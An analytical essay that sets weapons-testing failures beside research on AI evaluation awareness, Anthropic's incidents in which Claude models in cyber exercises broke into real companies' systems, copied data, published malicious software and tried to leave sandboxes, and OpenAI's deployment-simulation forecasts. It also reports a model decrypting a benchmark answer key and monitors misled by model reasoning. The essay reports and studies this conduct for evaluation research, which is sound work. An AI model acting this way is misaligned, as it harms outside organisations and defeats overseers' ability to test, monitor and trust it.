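In 2026 the same types of boat did better in public. *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) reports that a Saronic boat the Navy had sent overseas in March picked up the crew of a downed helicopter. The rescue came several weeks before Saronic's boats attacked the Iranian port. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Navy also used a GARC in an exercise to sink a retired warship, the Peleliu.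 The rescue is more informative because nobody had planned it, whereas the retired warship couldn't dodge or shoot back. Neither event shows that the boats now work well alongside other makers' boats. *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in June the GAO told the Navy to improve how it develops autonomous systems, in the public version of a classified 2025 report.

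### Anduril's drones in Florida and Ukraine

In November 2025 an American military plane over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida released an Altius, a winged drone made by Anduril, to test whether it could take flight and carry out surveillance. It nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. Soon afterwards a second Altius spiralled down in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* revealed both crashes and noted that Anduril had described the Altius as battle-ready.

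Anduril answered that failing in tests is the point of testing. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company's statement at length: "We do fail … a lot." Anduril said that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, and that reporters had picked out a few bad days. In one Altius trial, it said, routine checks showed that a software fault was making the launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers fixed the fault, and the drone flew two days later. Anduril also defended the exercise in which the Navy had to tow boats ashore. Such events bring together systems built on different assumptions, so Anduril considers them the right place for problems to appear.

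Much of this is right. If a company's drones never crashed in testing, the tests were probably too gentle, as the Navy's torpedo tests were. Semafor's technology columnist thought that if failed tests were the worst anyone could say about Anduril, the company was doing very well.

The defence is weaker for Ukraine, because soldiers who rely on a drone in battle have not volunteered for a test and can die if it fails. Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost drones early in the war that began in 2022. According to Reuters's sources, the drones struggled against Russian electronic warfare, and the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could throw a drone off its planned route. razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using Anduril's Altius drone in 2024 because it often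 lost communications and missed its targets.

Anduril's spokesperson was right to say that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the start of the war. The company says that jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent. But Russian forces had been jamming drones in eastern Ukraine since 2014, so the problem was already known, even if its intensity was a surprise.

Anduril responded by keeping engineers in Ukraine and redesigning the Ghost. It delivered the new model, the Ghost X, to the front in December 2023, and says it met new performance standards there and in American jamming tests. The evidence on the Altius is also mixed. Britain arranged a £30 million contract in March 2025 to send Ukraine a more advanced version for use in the Black Sea, and says the Ukrainian Navy is satisfied with it. The navy and the SBU could both be right, since they were probably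 judging different versions in different places.

In January 2025 a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers at a US Army exercise in Hohenfels, Germany, because of a rotor fault that Anduril says it has fixed. An Army spokesperson said the drone had performed strongly in cold, in heat and at high altitude, but that units wanted better power management in extreme cold. Anduril says one brigade flew the Ghost X nearly 400 times, for more than 200 hours, and fought "300 percent more effectively" than units without it. The percentage means little unless we know what the brigade measured. The flight count would be much more useful if Anduril also said how many flights ended in a crash.

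The same gap weakens Anduril's reply about the Altius, which it says has flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments. Reuters could not find out how many of the test flights had failed. A few crashes among thousands of flights would support the company's claim that these were isolated cases, but only Anduril can show how few there were. It seems to disclose failures mainly when reporters ask. The Next Web's *A rocket motor blew up at Anduril's Mississippi test site* (2026) reports that the motor exploded on a test stand in June 2026 and that the company confirmed this only after WIRED enquired. Anduril called the explosion routine, while insiders described a programme behind schedule. Both accounts may be true, and it is better for a motor to fail on a test stand than in use.

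### What the testers could have known

In the weighted sum for failure in use, the early trials of these weapons gave little or no weight to the situation that later mattered most. In most cases somebody already knew that this situation would arise:

| Condition that differed | What people knew beforehand | A trial that could have exposed the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payload (Mark 14) | The live warhead was heavier than the exercise head | Fire full-weight dummies through a net |
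| Speed at impact (Mark 14) | It was much faster than earlier torpedoes | Fire it at a cliff |
| Magnetic latitude (Mark 14) | The Navy might have to fight in the Pacific | Fire live torpedoes at old ships near the equator |
| Running time (Patriot) | By late 1990, batteries were staying in one place | Leave one on for four days |
| Weather (Ghost X) | Soldiers fight in extreme cold | Run the drone on a cold range until the power fails |
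| Jamming (Ghost, Altius) | Russia jammed satellite navigation, though not how heavily it would do so | Jam the drone on a range, and repeat as methods change |
| Other makers' machines (drone boats) | Boats and software from rival companies would work together | Stop one boat without warning in the path of another |

The table makes the testers look more careless than they were, because it was made in hindsight and omits the conditions that turned out not to matter. Ten conditions with two settings each, such as hot or cold and jammed or clear, make 1,024 combinations. No navy will run that many sea trials, but engineers can choose six runs in which every pair of settings from different conditions occurs together at least once. Those runs would catch a fault like the Patriot's, which required a long running time and a fast target, or the Mark 14's duds, which required high speed and a square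 hit. The method works only for conditions the testers have listed and for faults that appear nearly every time the two settings occur together, so a boat that collides once in 50 encounters would probably pass.

Someone also has to measure the result independently. More runs with the Mark 14's depth recorder would have produced more wrong logs.

Jamming is the hardest condition to reproduce, because the enemy changes it on purpose. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of reaching its target from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, largely because the drone no longer depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. It also says that target-recognition software needs constant new data from the battlefield, because the other side keeps finding better ways to hide. In 2021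 a tester could have jammed a Ghost with the methods Russia was known to use, but not with those its engineers had yet to invent, so even an excellent jamming trial goes out of date, perhaps within months.

Testers who can't foresee how people will use a weapon can still tell users what the tests covered. The Patriot's designers had assumed it would run for only a few hours at a time, and the crews at Dhahran could have tracked how long theirs had been running. A notice stating the longest run tested, with an order to restart the system before that limit, would have protected the barracks even if nobody had discovered the rounding error.

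## What happens when an AI system recognises a test, or takes reality for one?

The Mark 14 torpedo could not distinguish trials from combat, and it ran too deep in both. An AI model, however, sometimes infers from its input that it is being tested. If it then acts differently, the testers learn how it behaves when it infers that it is being tested, rather than how it behaves in deployment.

The effect can go either way. A model may behave better in a test because it expects someone to mark its conduct, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Its failure rate depends on what it takes its situation to be:

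failure rate = (share of runs it takes for tests × failure rate in those) + (share it takes for real × failure rate in those)

Suppose a model classifies 80 per cent of test runs as tests, but also 10 per cent of real uses. If it fails in 1 per cent of the runs it classifies as tests and 10 per cent of those it classifies as real, testers will measure a failure rate of 2.8 per cent and customers will experience 9.1 per cent. If we swap the two rates, so that the model fails more often in runs it classifies as tests, testers will measure 8.2 per cent and customers will experience 1.9 per cent. Evidence that a model recognises tests is therefore a reason to distrust its test results, but doesn't show whether they understate or overstate how often it fails in real use.

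### Three ways to measure awareness

The most direct method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five either-or questions about each transcript and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers. From these scores they calculated AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the commercial models, each company's newest did best.

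Asking "is this a test?" puts the idea into the model's context. If that raises every score equally, AUROC stays the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But the question may raise suspicion more about some transcripts than others, which could change their order. The wording of the question also affects the answer. GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind some benchmark tasks in programming and office work, but it did so about nine times in ten when asked where the same transcripts came from. A model could also lie about what it has recognised, and nobody has yet checked for that.

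The choice of real conversations also affects the result. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use. Differences between the models that wrote the conversations accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking of the models under test.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) put similar questions to 37 open models, which anyone can download and examine. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Much of the models' apparent awareness was recognition of a question format. In a harder version, where some tests looked like casual chat and some real requests looked like benchmark questions, the best model scored 0.622, and another fell from 0.676 to 0.508, barely above the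 0.5 expected by chance.

A second method is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and count how often it mentions a test. An advantage is that researchers don't have to raise the subject with the model. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI models, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs in one set of trials. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

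The count also depends heavily on the grader, so a claim that models rarely mention tests is hard to interpret without the grader's instructions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, collected 3,000 answers to questions from an honesty benchmark from each of six open models, and had another model score them from 0 to 3 for signs of awareness. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers scored 0. But when the researchers had answers rescored from 0 to 100, the share above zero for the fully trained Olmo models rose from 3–6 per cent to 57–67 per cent.

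The third method, probing, looks at the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. The two prompts in each pair were alike except that one implied a real user and the other an evaluator. At each layer of the network the researchers subtracted the activity for the second prompt from the activity for the first, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction v, and any new prompt x, with activity a(x), then gets a score:

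score(x) = a(x) · v

A higher score means that the activity looks more like that for a real user. At the best layer, this score separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. But it hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

A probe can therefore detect awareness that a model never states. Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts until one model's accuracy at recognising tests fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, but a probe could still distinguish tests from real conversations almost perfectly. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in topic and length, and the probe may be detecting those differences instead. Outsiders can't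 probe the leading commercial models because they have no access to the models' internal activity.

These methods don't measure one underlying trait. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of awareness and related behaviour across their models, and only one of the 15 pairs showed a statistically significant correlation.

### Does a model that notices behave differently?

Telling models outright that they are in a test provides the clearest evidence that awareness changes behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, in English and five Indian languages. Adding a note that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average, with a rise in every model and every language. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 3.9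 points. A note about logging for service quality raised refusals of harmful requests by only 2.5 points, while a note that a safety team would review the logs raised them by 7.1. The models were therefore responding to more than being recorded.

Real tests are seldom labelled this openly, so their effect may well be smaller. The idea of a test may also not be what matters. Nayan and colleagues found that 35 open models complied with 18 per cent of harmful requests on average. Adding a note that a grader would assess the answer cut this to 13.2 per cent, and a note that the situation was real cut it to 12.2 per cent. Perhaps any hint that the answer matters makes a model more careful. If so, a safety test would overstate how safely the model behaves with casual users, but not how safely it behaves when the stakes are clear.

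Heidari and colleagues cite work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted remarks about being tested into models' reasoning and saw only limited changes in behaviour. But they also cite one result in which reasoning about a test made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and another in which it made models less likely to take covert actions.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the conflict. The researchers found the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most when a model was writing about being tested, and held them at their ordinary level. The models then almost stopped mentioning tests, and one of them, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests. This drop does not prove that awareness had been causing the refusals, because it also occurred in runs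 where the model had said nothing about a test, and the written remarks accounted for only 4 to 10 per cent of it. The same neurons also directly pushed the model towards refusing. When the researchers left that push in place, about half of the lost refusals came back.

An experiment that switches off a model's awareness of being tested may thus also switch off its caution, which would exaggerate the effect of awareness. Researchers who edit only the model's written remarks may miss recognition that has already happened inside the network. Both sides could be right about what they measured. A transcript that doesn't mention a test therefore isn't reassuring to a tester. Heidari and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on descriptions of how evaluations work scored as safer without ever mentioning an evaluation.

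Recognising a test can also inflate a capability score. In one reported case, Claude Opus 4.6 was stuck on questions from a web-search benchmark, worked out which benchmark it was, and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded this way on two of 1,266 problems, too few to distort the score much, but a more capable model might do it more often.

### Claude on the open internet

In 2026 several Claude models made the opposite mistake. Anthropic was testing their hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a practice network. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. As usual in such tests, the safeguards that stop customers from using the models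 to hack were off.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, and Anthropic began to search its own records two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, that nobody had noticed at the time. That is about one run in 23,500, but it isn't a failure rate, because the total includes every run in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet, whether or not it did.

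The search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit evaluator. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

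| Model | What happened | What the model took its target for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke its practice target by accident and tried to give up, but the command for quitting didn't work. It then entered an outsider's system | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | A real company, and a permitted target |
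| Internal research model | Its practice target shut down on schedule. It entered an unrelated company's system and stopped on recognising the company | Part of a replica of the whole internet, until near the end |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database | Part of a simulation |

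### July's explanation and September's correction

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It said the models had been "arguably reasonable" in taking real systems for simulated ones after reading that they had no internet access. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

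By 31 August, Anthropic was identifying faults in the models as well as in the set-up (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 9 September it published a full assessment that blamed two tendencies in the models. The first was "biased reasoning", which meant selectively interpreting evidence to justify carrying on. The second was "recklessness", which meant being willing to continue the task even when this could do harm.

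The best evidence of bias concerns Mythos 5. The researchers showed the outputs that the model had received from outside systems, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated such evidence as a sign of the real internet only about 1 per cent of the time.

The copies hadn't read the original instructions, and a model with good reason to think it is in an exercise should discount realistic details, because designers add them on purpose. But enough of these details should still change its mind. Suppose a model starts out 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, then meets independent signs that are each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven of them, it should think the real internet more likely. The signs in this run weren't all independent,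 but there were many more than seven. Yet when the researchers paused the transcript at different points and asked the model about real-world effects, the share of answers admitting the possibility fell from about 88 per cent early in the run to almost none by the time the model published its software.

The evidence that Mythos 5 was reckless is that changing what it said about its situation didn't change what it did. The researchers edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. It gave up that route only when the transcript explicitly said that the system was on the public internet.

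Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission. Asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89 per cent of the time, but it also claimed to have authorisation 75 per cent of the time. Clearer signs that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69 per cent to 23 per cent, and an explicit instruction cut it to zero.

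The encouraging example from July also looked weaker after the researchers replayed the internal research model's transcript from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped. The model stopped within ten further actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. Anthropic had drawn hope from one lucky run, much as viewers of Tesla's film might have drawn hope from a single successful drive.

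Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The other two methods of measuring awareness gave inconsistent results here too. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to one follow-up question, and in 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as private. A tool that translates internal activity into text found signs of "this is real" in 19 per cent of the actions where the written reasoning described the environment as simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes made up.

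A separate incident suggests that the false statement about internet access was not the whole cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise that AISI ran with Mythos 5, for which it had deliberately switched on internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

### Staging the accident

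Anthropic then built tests that imitated the incidents. In one, an automated auditor gave a model a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet. The exercise had no solution inside the permitted area, and the researchers counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another test, the model was given ordinary programming work that it couldn't finish without trying to get out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs.

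| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that its newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5. Both did better than every older model in the sandbox test, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which had both been involved in real incidents. With 150 runs, a figure like 31 per cent can vary by about 7 points either way by chance, so the small differences mean little. Mythos 5 did unusually badly in the hacking exercise, but the results there show no sign of steady progress from older to newer models.

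The company gives several reasons to doubt that these rates would hold in real use. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed exercise would probably produce less of it. Nobody knows how often deployed models are given an impossible task with unclear permissions. And whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had correctly treated some or all of the situation as fake in its reasoning. Language models played the people in the auditor's scenarios, and their messages may have sounded machine-written.

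More realistic simulations wouldn't solve that last problem. The danger in the incidents was that a model would mistake reality for a simulation. A simulation can measure how a model behaves once it takes its situation to be simulated, but not how often it makes that mistake about a real situation, because everything in the test is simulated.

Replaying the original transcripts is better in this respect because the evidence in them came from the real internet. Opus 5 always declined to continue from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it nearly always continued from the point where the internal research model had begun its attack. Mythos 5.1 held back in 75 to 85 per cent of replays at the three points tested. But these figures cover only the next step in a transcript that another model had written.

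XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in tests after the AISI incident. The models may have been trained better, or they may have known they were being evaluated. Either would lower the rates of bad behaviour, so the rates alone can't show which explanation is correct.

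### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic admits that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never staged a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area. Each condition is easy to arrange, but nobody had thought to try the combination that caused the failure. The Patriot's failure also came from an untried combination, a long running time and a fast target.

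Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on staged alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more pleasant to use. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. The small difference in average scores may have hidden a large difference in rare situations.

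Outside testing before release didn't reveal the problem either. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks tested ability, so they were unlikely to show what the model would do when a task was impossible and the workaround involved using somebody else's computer.

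So an accidental deployment exposed a failure that the staged tests had missed. The deployment was unusual, because the models had instructions to break into computers and none of the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. The accident is therefore strong evidence that these models can behave this way, but it is little help in estimating how often customers will see it.

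Failures in real use also went unnoticed until somebody read the records. When Anthropic first reported the incidents, neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed the intrusion, and the January incident went undetected for about seven months. Automated review can miss failures too, because a model's reasoning can mislead the monitor reading it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, which contained repeated claims that everything was simulated, and about half when the reasoning was removed. The Claude model that reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts could have made the same mistake, although it did find the four known incidents.

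Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could reproduce the failure as often as it liked without endangering anyone, as the submariners did with their net, so the new tests are useful for checking repairs. They are weaker evidence of whether the auditors would catch the next failure, because the auditors designed them around one they had already seen.

METR may provide a less partial account. In September it signed an agreement to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and other transcripts. Its October review of Anthropic's risk report was much more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing.

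Testers can make a test harder to recognise by making it more realistic, as OpenAI tries to do when it simulates deployment. But this may also make a model more likely to mistake reality for a test, because if tests look just like the world, the model can't use realism to tell them apart. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards "simulation" when in doubt because so many of their training environments are simulations.

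One remedy is to give the model rules that apply even if it guesses wrongly whether its environment is real. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which was false in all four incidents. The new instruction would have applied whether the internet was real or simulated, but it might not have been enough for Mythos 5. In replays, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came three turns earlier, and these runs lasted for hundreds of turns.

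## Do forecasts made before release come true?

A test built from real conversations gives a model few clues that it is being tested, and it gives the developer a forecast to check after release. If an unreleased model misbehaves in 20 out of 100,000 ordinary conversations, the developer can predict about the same rate for the released model, then compare that prediction with the actual rate. Sponsors of staged trials rarely make forecasts that can be checked this way. HII, for example, used the term "mission-ready" without giving a failure rate that anyone could check at sea.

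OpenAI calls its version of this method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on the company's ChatGPT models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and reported both the accurate and the inaccurate forecasts.

### From old conversations to a forecast

To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, the researchers took a random sample of recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2, the model then in service, and used software to remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated auditor searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed before. For each kind on the list, the researchers fixed the instructions for an automated grader and recorded the share of replies it flagged as their final forecast. After the release,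 they ran the same grader on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compared the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate speech, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. The researchers reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models had come out. They committed to forecasts before seeing the outcome only for GPT-5.4.

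They also preregistered three hypotheses, or filed them publicly in advance. They expected the simulation to beat the assumption that each behaviour would continue at its old rate. They expected it to beat OpenAI's existing test, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They also expected no new kind of misaligned behaviour to appear in more than about 0.003 per cent of GPT-5.4's conversations.

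### Hits and misses

The hard prompts cover only forbidden content, where 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes correctly, and the hard prompts 7. The hard prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models, so they missed three changes in its rate, one of them nearly eighteenfold. Only four of the 13 changes involved GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted all four correctly, against two for the hard prompts. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance.

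OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecaster would also get a high correlation by knowing only that some behaviours, such as stating falsehoods, are far more common than others, such as praising extremists.

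The GPT-5.4 forecasts ranged from excellent to badly wrong. These are some of them, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
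| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a system uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it were doing a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall steeply, but it tripled. Over ten million replies, that means 3,520 cases instead of the predicted 170. This behaviour is a minor dishonesty, but a developer who made the same error about leaked passwords would be in serious trouble.

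Assuming that nothing would change worked about as well as the simulation. The registered score for each behaviour, where p is the forecast rate and q the rate in use, was

loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

A lower loss is better, and the loss is large when a forecaster predicts that a behaviour will be very rare and it turns out to be fairly common. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher because its misses on invented facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success on tools.

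OpenAI emphasises the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For eight of them, the simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. This comparison favours the simulation, because "no change" is bound to be a poor forecast for behaviours selected for having changed, and nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be.

The only forecasts that the team completed before GPT-5.4 came out did not convincingly beat either the hard prompts or the old rates. The team registered those forecasts on 6 March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, it corrected two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. The simulation's lead over the hard prompts was of a size that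 chance would produce about 13 per cent of the time in the March version, 0.6 per cent in the April version and 4.7 per cent after the corrections. No version clearly beat the old rates. Williams and colleagues disclose all this in an appendix, while the company says in its announcement only that it preregistered the predictions.

### Why the forecasts missed

To find the source of the errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again, this time on conversations that users had really had with GPT-5.4. The rerun let them split each error into two parts:

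forecast ÷ rate in use = (forecast ÷ rate in rerun) × (rate in rerun ÷ rate in use)

The forecast and the rerun differ only in which users' conversations they start from, so the ratio between them shows how much the change in users mattered. The rerun and real use involve the same model and the same kind of conversation, so any difference between them comes from the imitation environment.

Flaws in the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the kind that serves customers, and they have since fixed this. That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4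 came out only about three months apart, so users had little time or reason to change how they used the models. A model with a striking new ability might attract different requests.

Rates also change while a model is in use. For the typical behaviour, they varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts its models' standing instructions after release. GPT-5.4's score comes from two weeks in March and might have been different in another two weeks.

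OpenAI didn't score its next set of forecasts, which it published in the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. It then changed the simulation so much that it called a fair check infeasible in the GPT-5.6 card, and promised to make one possible in future. It did rerun GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, and found that the environment alone still made the median rate wrong by a factor of 1.5.

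### Could the model tell?

GPT-5.2 could barely distinguish the simulated conversations from real use. Williams and colleagues had the model label transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4 per cent of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of the simulated ones and at least 98.9 per cent of the runs in every group of conventional tests. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The model's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018 per cent of real replies and 0.007 per cent of simulated ones, compared with 26.8 per cent in a set of tests for scheming.

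If a model believes it is being tested in the same share of runs during the trial as in use, that belief should distort the two rates about equally. Conventional tests are far from meeting this condition. But the result covers only one model in ordinary chat, and agents are harder to fool.

### Agents and public conversations

A developer can't replay an agent's work exactly, because each step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. So OpenAI has a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. The second model can consult the original run, a copy of the code from the time and a database of past responses, and it has read-only access to the network. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by its staff, giving a judge pairs of runs, one real and one simulated,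 and asking which was real. The judge wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6 per cent of the time when the second model had none of these resources, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

One forecast made this way has roughly come true. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that it found an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use. In one case, the model couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. But some of the tasks in the simulation came from staff already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast wasn't fully independent of the model's real use.

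OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 seriously unwanted actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of its runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. Because several models produced that traffic, the gap may exist because Astra's reasoning mentions tests more often in every setting, including real use. OpenAI also found that reasoning about graders and monitoring was about as common in real use as in simulation. Astra still had fewer flagged actions than Sol in the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, though unstated awareness could have affected that result. The card lists no simulation of ChatGPT conversations.

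Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. When OpenAI's researchers used it in place of recent traffic, the average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts based on WildChat identified the better-behaved of two models about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages.

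Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may measure general quality more than dangerous tendencies. They couldn't compare the results with real use of the other companies' models, because those conversations are private too.

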